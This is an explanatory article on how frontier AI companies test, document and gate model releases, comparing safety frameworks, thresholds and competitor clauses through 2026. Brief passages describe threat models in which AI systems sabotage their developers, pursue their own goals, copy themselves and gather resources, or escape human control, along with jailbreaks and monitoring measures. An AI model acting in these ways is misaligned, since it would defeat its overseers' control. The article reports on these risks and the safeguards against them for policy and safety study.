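# Release norms for frontier AI: red-teaming, system cards, responsible scaling policies and government intervention

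## What a frontier AI release is and how the practice began

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the best-known ones. A release makes a model available outside the company that built it, either to everyone or to selected users. Since 2023, these three companies and a handful of others have followed a similar routine for releases. The company tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds protections, attacks those protections, publishes a report and then releases the model on a date it chooses. Governments encouraged this routine but did not interfere with release dates until June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models and asked OpenAI to restrict a new one.

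### Weights, servers and safeguards

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019, had 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a release decision is largely about who gets the weights.

A frontier model's weights usually stay on servers that the company controls. The public uses the model through a chat website, and other firms' software connects through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the server and returns the answers. The company can turn away a customer, change the model overnight or switch it off. Alternatively, a company can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model. Anyone can then download the model, and nobody, including the company, can undo the release.

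Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or theft of a model. Some are in the model's weights, such as training to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Many others run on the server. Anthropic's October 2024 plan, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), has four layers of safeguards. Access controls let a vetted safety tester have looser settings than the public. Classifiers, which are models that spot harmful text, score each request and each answer while the main model is still writing. Slower classifiers review conversations afterwards, with a model that needs little compute scanning the text and a stronger one examining anything suspicious. Finally, Anthropic planned to make repairs quickly whenever a jailbreak appeared, meaning an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

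Someone who downloads a model's weights gets none of those four layers and can also retrain the model. OpenAI reported an early demonstration of such retraining in 2019. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist material, from white supremacist to jihadist, and it could then generate synthetic propaganda for each ideology.

Keeping the weights on the company's own servers removes only part of the danger. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy (2023) separated the risks of people using a model from the risks of possessing one. Even before release, a thief could steal the weights, or the model could cause harm while the company uses it internally. Securing the weights therefore counts as a safeguard, and a company can face a safety decision long before it has a launch date.

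### The usual order of work

Most releases of a frontier model go through something like these steps:

1. Testers measure what the model can do in dangerous fields such as biological weapons and hacking, preferably on a version with few safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. These tests are capability evaluations.
2. The company compares the results with its capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance in the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards.
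3. Engineers add the safeguards that go with the threshold.
4. Red-teamers attack them, trying to make the model or its safeguards fail before real attackers do.
5. Staff write up the capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards in a system card, which the company publishes with the model.
6. Executives decide whether to release.
7. The company ships.
8. Staff monitor use, repair weaknesses and cut off abusers.

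In practice the steps overlap and repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, describes several rounds of red-teaming, with a new round as OpenAI added each layer of protection. The outside experts' findings also helped OpenAI choose which automatic tests to build.

In 2026, comparison with thresholds affected how OpenAI handled a model named Astra. Internal tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's framework. On August 7 OpenAI paused its internal activities on the model until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. After more evaluations, the company announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many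 well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for release. The earlier pause on internal activities fits the company's current approach, described in its November 2026 *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which safeguards start with sealed-off computing environments during research and continue through internal use to public release.

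"Secure, then ship" is a fair short name for this order, but no single document sets it out as a rule. OpenAI alone covers it across its Preparedness Framework, a system card for each model, and the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, comes closest to a written rule. Its staff first develop safeguards, then write a safety case, an argument open to assessment that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. General release follows only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves the case. However, the procedure applies only to models with particular critical capabilities, and the governance body is part of the company.

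"Secure" is also a stronger claim than the companies make. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's protections were limited and, in some cases, brittle. It also said that one aim of deployment was to learn from it, which only makes sense if the company expected to find problems after launch.

### Who signs off

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety framework, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on the point that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

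At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then judges the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy (OpenAI, 2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership can reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases (Google, 2026).

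In each company, the people who approve the release answer to the organisation that gains from it. The company can also reorganise the teams that prepare the evidence. In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which had assessed the gravest risks, and divided its work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian site ixbt.com in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The Preparedness Framework stayed in force.

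### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Fearing that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, OpenAI withheld the full version, its training code and its data, and published a much smaller version instead. It described this as an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, so it expected to gain time at most.

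In May 2019 the experiment got a name, staged release, which means publishing a family of models gradually, from small to large. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the purpose as allowing time between sizes to analyze risks and benefits. OpenAI published a model with 345 million parameters (roughly, weights) that month and shared the larger versions with chosen partners in AI and security. Others briefly took the same approach. OpenAI noted that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, had held back a large GPT-2 model of its own, and that the academic team behind Grover, a similar model, had also held theirs back.

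Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full weights. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. By then other groups had already released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the staged release partly to give the field a complete test case. The episode established that a company could hold back a model on safety grounds, but it is impossible to tell from it whether the delay prevented any harm.

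Documentation of AI models grew out of concern about biased software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, responded to errors that people had discovered only after products were in use. Commercial face recognition, for example, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The paper proposed that each released model come with a record of one or two pages, with nine sections covering, among other things, the model's intended uses, test data and performance for different groups of people. Its two worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Model cards informed buyers and users but set no conditions for release. OpenAI attached a card on this pattern to the final GPT-2.

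With GPT-4 in 2023, the card grew to describe a whole system, including rules of use, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and to cover the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to nuclear risk, and compared an early version of the model with the safer version it launched. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. The finding was limited because the centre could not train the model further for the task and did not have access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to the weaknesses that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI disclosed both limitations in the card, which made it useful to outsiders.

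Within months, in July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised internal and external testing of their models before release, protection of unreleased model weights, and public reports on their models' capabilities and limits. The commitments turned the habit of a few laboratories into a public pledge, though there was no penalty for breaking it.

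On September 19, 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked the tests to consequences. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind what a level required. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which is now an independent organisation called METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a published framework. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, says such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

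Sixteen companies spread this approach to the rest of the industry when they signed commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. OpenAI had little to do to meet the deadline because it had already published a framework in December 2023, which it cited in its update for Paris (OpenAI, 2025). The firms without a framework had more to do, but each still set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance.

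### The assumption about timing

All of this rests on an assumption that the developer controls when, and to whom, a model goes out. It has four parts:

1. Nobody outside the company can block a release.
2. Nobody outside the company can recall a model after its release.
3. The company alone chooses who gets access.
4. The company can wait without losing too much to its rivals.

For most of the period from 2019 to 2024, nobody seriously tested the first three. OpenAI alone decided which partners received the large versions of GPT-2 and when the public would get them. Anthropic still describes its policy as a "voluntary framework". Whether a model can be recalled depends on how it was released. A company can switch off a model it serves from its own machines, but no company or government can retrieve the published weights of GPT-2.

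It was doubtful from the start that a developer could delay a release without falling behind its rivals. While OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, rivals published larger models. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, partly because it was concerned that a race would lower standards. It also asked expert forecasters how to slow such a race, and one of their suggestions was to delay the launch by another six months. OpenAI went ahead in March 2023. Anthropic has since argued, as a matter of policy, that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic sells its models, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. The argument may still be right, in which case a developer's freedom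 to choose its own release date contributes much less to safety than the early frameworks implied.

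## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they require

If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards ready before it trains the model further or releases it. Companies write this rule in advance, partly to avoid arguing about principles when a launch date is close.

### How the if-then rule works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, describes in detail capability thresholds and the safeguards they require, for example for weapons of mass destruction.

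Anthropic started from the threat that people without specialist training might build and use such a weapon. Few people know how to do this today. A model that supplied the missing knowledge could greatly increase the number of possible attackers, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep up.

It then defined the threshold at which the threat would become real. A model would reach this threshold, named CBRN-3 after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon.

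Full testing takes a lot of work, so Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. One sign was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Another was six months' worth of improvements made after training. If either applied, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the capability threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed it.

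A model that passed the CBRN-3 threshold required ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from thieves who lacked a government's resources. Anthropic also had to run further tests to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company had to reduce the risk by other means until they were.

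The safeguards depend on the threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The main worry was that such a model might sabotage Anthropic from inside, which filtering the public's questions would not prevent. The policy instead required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

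### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic has changed its framework more than once. Its safety levels originally described models as well as safeguards, and since October 2024 they have described only safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, "ASL-3" survives as a name for protections that the company already runs. There is no list of ASL-4 controls, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid for abilities that do not exist yet. The policy has four thresholds:

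- **Known weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons.** A well-funded team can use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.
- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access and independence to plausibly sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors.
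- **Automated research.** AI can replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plans and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at about SL4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. At that level, even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, since its rivals might not follow them.

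The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it could open new routes to such harm. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, which is why OpenAI placed an internal pause on Astra.

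The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation of people. The framework takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Google sets an alert threshold below each level so that tests can show a model is getting close while there is still time to prepare.

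| Framework | What triggers action | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Staff cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold | The safeguards listed for that threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The company judges that it has met one of four thresholds | Its own planned measures, with an account in a periodic Risk Report | The same two people, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
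| OpenAI, 2025 text | High or Critical capability in one of three fields | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Senior leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and under a board committee's oversight |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 text | A model reaches a critical capability level | Stronger security for the weights, and a safety case before general release | A corporate governance body |

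The same model could face different requirements at different companies. Astra's hacking ability put it in OpenAI's highest category, but Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 only listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd but acknowledges an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to count.

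The companies also set different thresholds for how much AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI also has a High threshold, well below Critical, for a model that is as useful to each researcher as a strong mid-career engineer.

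Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses what a model would add to particular disaster scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. If the model would give significant help, Meta promised not to release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. If it would uniquely enable one of the disasters, Meta promised to stop development. This second threshold is hard to meet, because a model does not uniquely enable a disaster that an attacker could cause with some other tool.

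xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a more numerical approach in August 2025. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider can check numbers like these, which is a real advantage over a phrase like "significantly help". But they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so they say little about how dangerous the model would be if somebody got around those safeguards.

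METR compared the twelve published frameworks and found that most had similar components: thresholds, security for the weights, safeguards on use, conditions for halting release or development, and some procedure for accountability and revision. The threats they covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. So the companies broadly agree on the structure of the frameworks and differ mostly on where to set the thresholds and how firmly to commit to a response.

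### Acting without proof: ASL-3 in May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company said it could not rule out that the model passed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 passed the threshold.

In one test, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. This is a substantial improvement, but the test assessed only written plans, so it could not show how many of the planners would have succeeded in a laboratory.

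Under version 2.2, this doubt was enough to require action. Anthropic's protections against misuse included the kinds of classifiers and access controls it had planned in October 2024, along with rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks. It also reported more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. The company also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so a slow connection gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

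It made sense for Anthropic to activate the safeguards before it was certain that it needed them. Unnecessary safeguards would have cost money and blocked some harmless questions, but without necessary ones the company might have helped somebody build a weapon. Early activation also let staff practise running the system.

However, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The previous version had explicitly made this exception only for those working for a state. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of prohibited requests, than from theft by one of its few employees with enough access. The argument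 is reasonable, but it is still uncomfortable that a company could relax a standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic later cited the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to rely less on thresholds. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company said its biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made it hard to use thresholds as clear red lines for public agreement. This is true if thresholds are meant to convince other companies and governments. It is a weaker criticism of the rule itself, since version 2.2 provided for unclear results and Anthropic had successfully used that provision.

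When the threshold concerned AI research, Anthropic resolved doubt in its own favour, which it had not done with Opus 4. In February 2026 it determined that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Resolving the doubt this way probably made little practical difference, because ASL-3 security was already in place and the report covered much of what the threshold would have required.

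### Automated AI research and the 81× example

Of the capabilities that have thresholds, automated research most affects how quickly models reach the other thresholds. If AI greatly accelerates AI development, models could pass all the others in quick succession, with little time to build safeguards for any of them.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which several conditions have to hold:

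1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline means both the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even further.

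Anthropic gives an example of what "double" the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows by a factor of 3 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two normal years' progress would happen in one year, and effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Because this kind of growth compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly factor, from 9 to 81. Doubling the factor to 18 would be a much smaller acceleration. In the example, effective compute normally doubles about every 3.8 months. At the threshold it would double about every 1.9 months.

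The arithmetic also shows why Anthropic distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. If AI improves only the algorithms and compute still grows by a factor of 3, efficiency would have to grow by a factor of 27 to reach a combined factor of 81. That is three normal years of efficiency improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Doubling each researcher's productivity might not come close to this, since experiments still take time and computing power.

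METR's findings at Anthropic illustrate the gap between individual productivity and the pace of AI progress. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, however, the company's benchmark scores had grown at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The employees may have overestimated their productivity, but even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not imply that progress was 12 times as fast.

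The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If benchmark scores tracked effective compute exactly, that interval would correspond to yearly growth of between 27× and about 470× in Anthropic's example. Because this range includes the 81× threshold, the best available measurements cannot establish which side of it the company is on.

Anthropic has had trouble with the definition too. Its February 2026 policy described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could have referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The threshold is meant to identify the start of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build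 the next one faster, and steady progress might not lead to that. Anthropic acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### When Anthropic reached the threshold

Anthropic's next Risk Report covered its models up to July 15, one week after the July change. In the public version, published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, however, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

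METR had access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the 81× example, that would mean growth of about 76×, so "less than 2" was accurate but rather misleading. However, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

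METR's broader investigation ran until late October and included models that Anthropic had not released. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it put the current speed-up at about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading the results that the threshold "has already been crossed".

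Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

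On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to count acceleration it expects, and the company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. Using forecasts is sensible because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the company has already done the research that caused it. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

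Version 3.4 sets out what the company plans to do at this point. It will pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will assess its models systematically for dangerous goals. It will also develop internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its reward programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this red-teaming goal as completed on October 6 for its biological weapons classifiers. The company will report on all of this work and have at least one outside expert review the report.

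None of these measures is a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic promises to delay development or release only under certain conditions concerning its competitors, though it can choose to pause at any time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The company was also considering a policy update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

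### Vague thresholds and self-judgement

The main criticism of all these frameworks is that the thresholds are vague and the companies themselves decide when they have reached them. The thresholds depend on phrases such as "significantly help", "substantially attributable" and "strong argument", which a company under commercial pressure can interpret in its own favor or rewrite. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the framework rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. He regards it as a plan of action without real commitments.

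Independent ratings support part of this criticism. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for twelve companies' frameworks. Its 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second at 33%. Even a framework that combined the best mark on every criterion would have scored 52%. Common weaknesses included the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk and the lack of clear thresholds for pausing development.

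The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-. The institute and SaferAI both favour stricter regulation, and low marks support their case. SaferAI also graded written policies, so a company could score well without following its own. Both sets of ratings predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, so the 35% is for a version no longer in force.

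The companies have a fair defense of vague thresholds, which is that a precise rule written early can easily be wrong, and a company that follows it may spend its effort on the wrong danger. Anthropic's first policy set a precise threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, and reaching it would automatically have required ASL-3 safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had set, did not justify those safeguards. It also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

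Their answer on self-judgement is weaker. Anthropic does invite outside review, and METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But reviewers can only criticise, and the company still decides. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. None of the frameworks compared here gives outsiders that power.

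## Competitor clauses and the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

A company that holds back a dangerous model bears the whole burden of waiting, and the public may gain little if a rival releases a similar model a month later. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all the companies held back, but none of them achieves much alone. Google DeepMind used the term in February 2025 about the security of model weights. One company's careful security benefits society much less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another company.

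Suppose four companies offer models that can help build a weapon, all with weak safeguards. A terrorist needs only one of them, and if one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own release adds almost nothing to the danger, yet the danger exists only because of what the four have done together. A company's marginal risk is the danger it adds given what the others are doing, while its absolute risk is the danger from its models considered on their own.

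Developers also worry about falling behind if they pause alone, which is a harder argument to check. Outsiders can test whether a rival's public model helps with weapons, but they have no comparable way to test a company's belief that the world is safer with that company in the lead.

### How OpenAI and Google allow for rivals

Safety frameworks deal with the problem through competitor clauses, which let a company take its rivals' behaviour into account. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI considers the possibility that another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that field, on three conditions:

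1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) correctly reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model after a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". However, the clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, not drop them.

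The third condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because only the better-protected one may relax. But it also lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard, and if that developer has almost no safeguards, "more protective" is easy to achieve. The first condition helps less than it seems to, since attackers who already have a careless company's model gain little from a second one.

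OpenAI can also take rivals into account without announcing it. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement.

The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' models a routine factor in the company's decisions. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google counts the extra risk from its own release as probably low. It can also accept weaker security for the weights than it recommends, for instance if that security matches what others apply to similar models. It does not promise to announce such a decision. However, for the risk that a model might escape human control, Google's list of factors for judging safeguards leaves out rivals' models. This makes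 sense, because an uncontrolled model is no less dangerous when another company has one too.

Anthropic's policy had a competitor clause from the beginning, according to a footnote in Williams and Freund's commentary. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, broadened the clause to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

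### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Despite this clause, which was in a footnote, the old policy read like a firm promise. In version 2.2, Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The standard was absolute risk, so a rival's bad behaviour was an excuse only under the footnote.

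Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with three things. The first is a set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections and publishing regular Risk Reports. The second is a separate, more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. The third is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments".

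The commitments Anthropic gave up in the 2026 rewrite were mostly about future measures, and it did not weaken any protection already in place. It moved security at RAND's level 4 from its own commitments to the recommendations for the industry. It also stopped promising a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model able to automate an entry-level researcher's work.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to begin with strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements would have much the same result if every company knew what the others were doing. In practice companies keep their models and security secret, so the default matters a great deal. When Anthropic lacks evidence about its rivals,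 it no longer has to apply the strict safeguards that the old policy required.

The Roadmap goals are at least specific. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for its internal red-teaming goal and had "moderate confidence" of success. It finished early, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It has promised to try not to make goals easier simply because it cannot meet them. In October it added the goal of producing a policy framework on the speed of AI research by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

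Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. In April it added that it might pause even when none of its formal conditions for doing so applied. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A May revision mainly concerned the threshold for novel weapons. In July, along with its changes to the research threshold, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing a completely unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance and instead guaranteed one to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

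### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the automated research threshold.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development and release until it has one. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
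- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can assess it, and delay until it does.
- **General upleveling.** A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to reach the same standard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

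The two promises to delay leave a large gap. One applies only if no competitor is close, and the other only if every close competitor is demonstrably careful. If two rivals are close and only one is careful, neither promise applies and the policy requires no delay. The gap is consistent with Anthropic's argument, since the collective action problem is worst in that situation, but the situation also seems likely.

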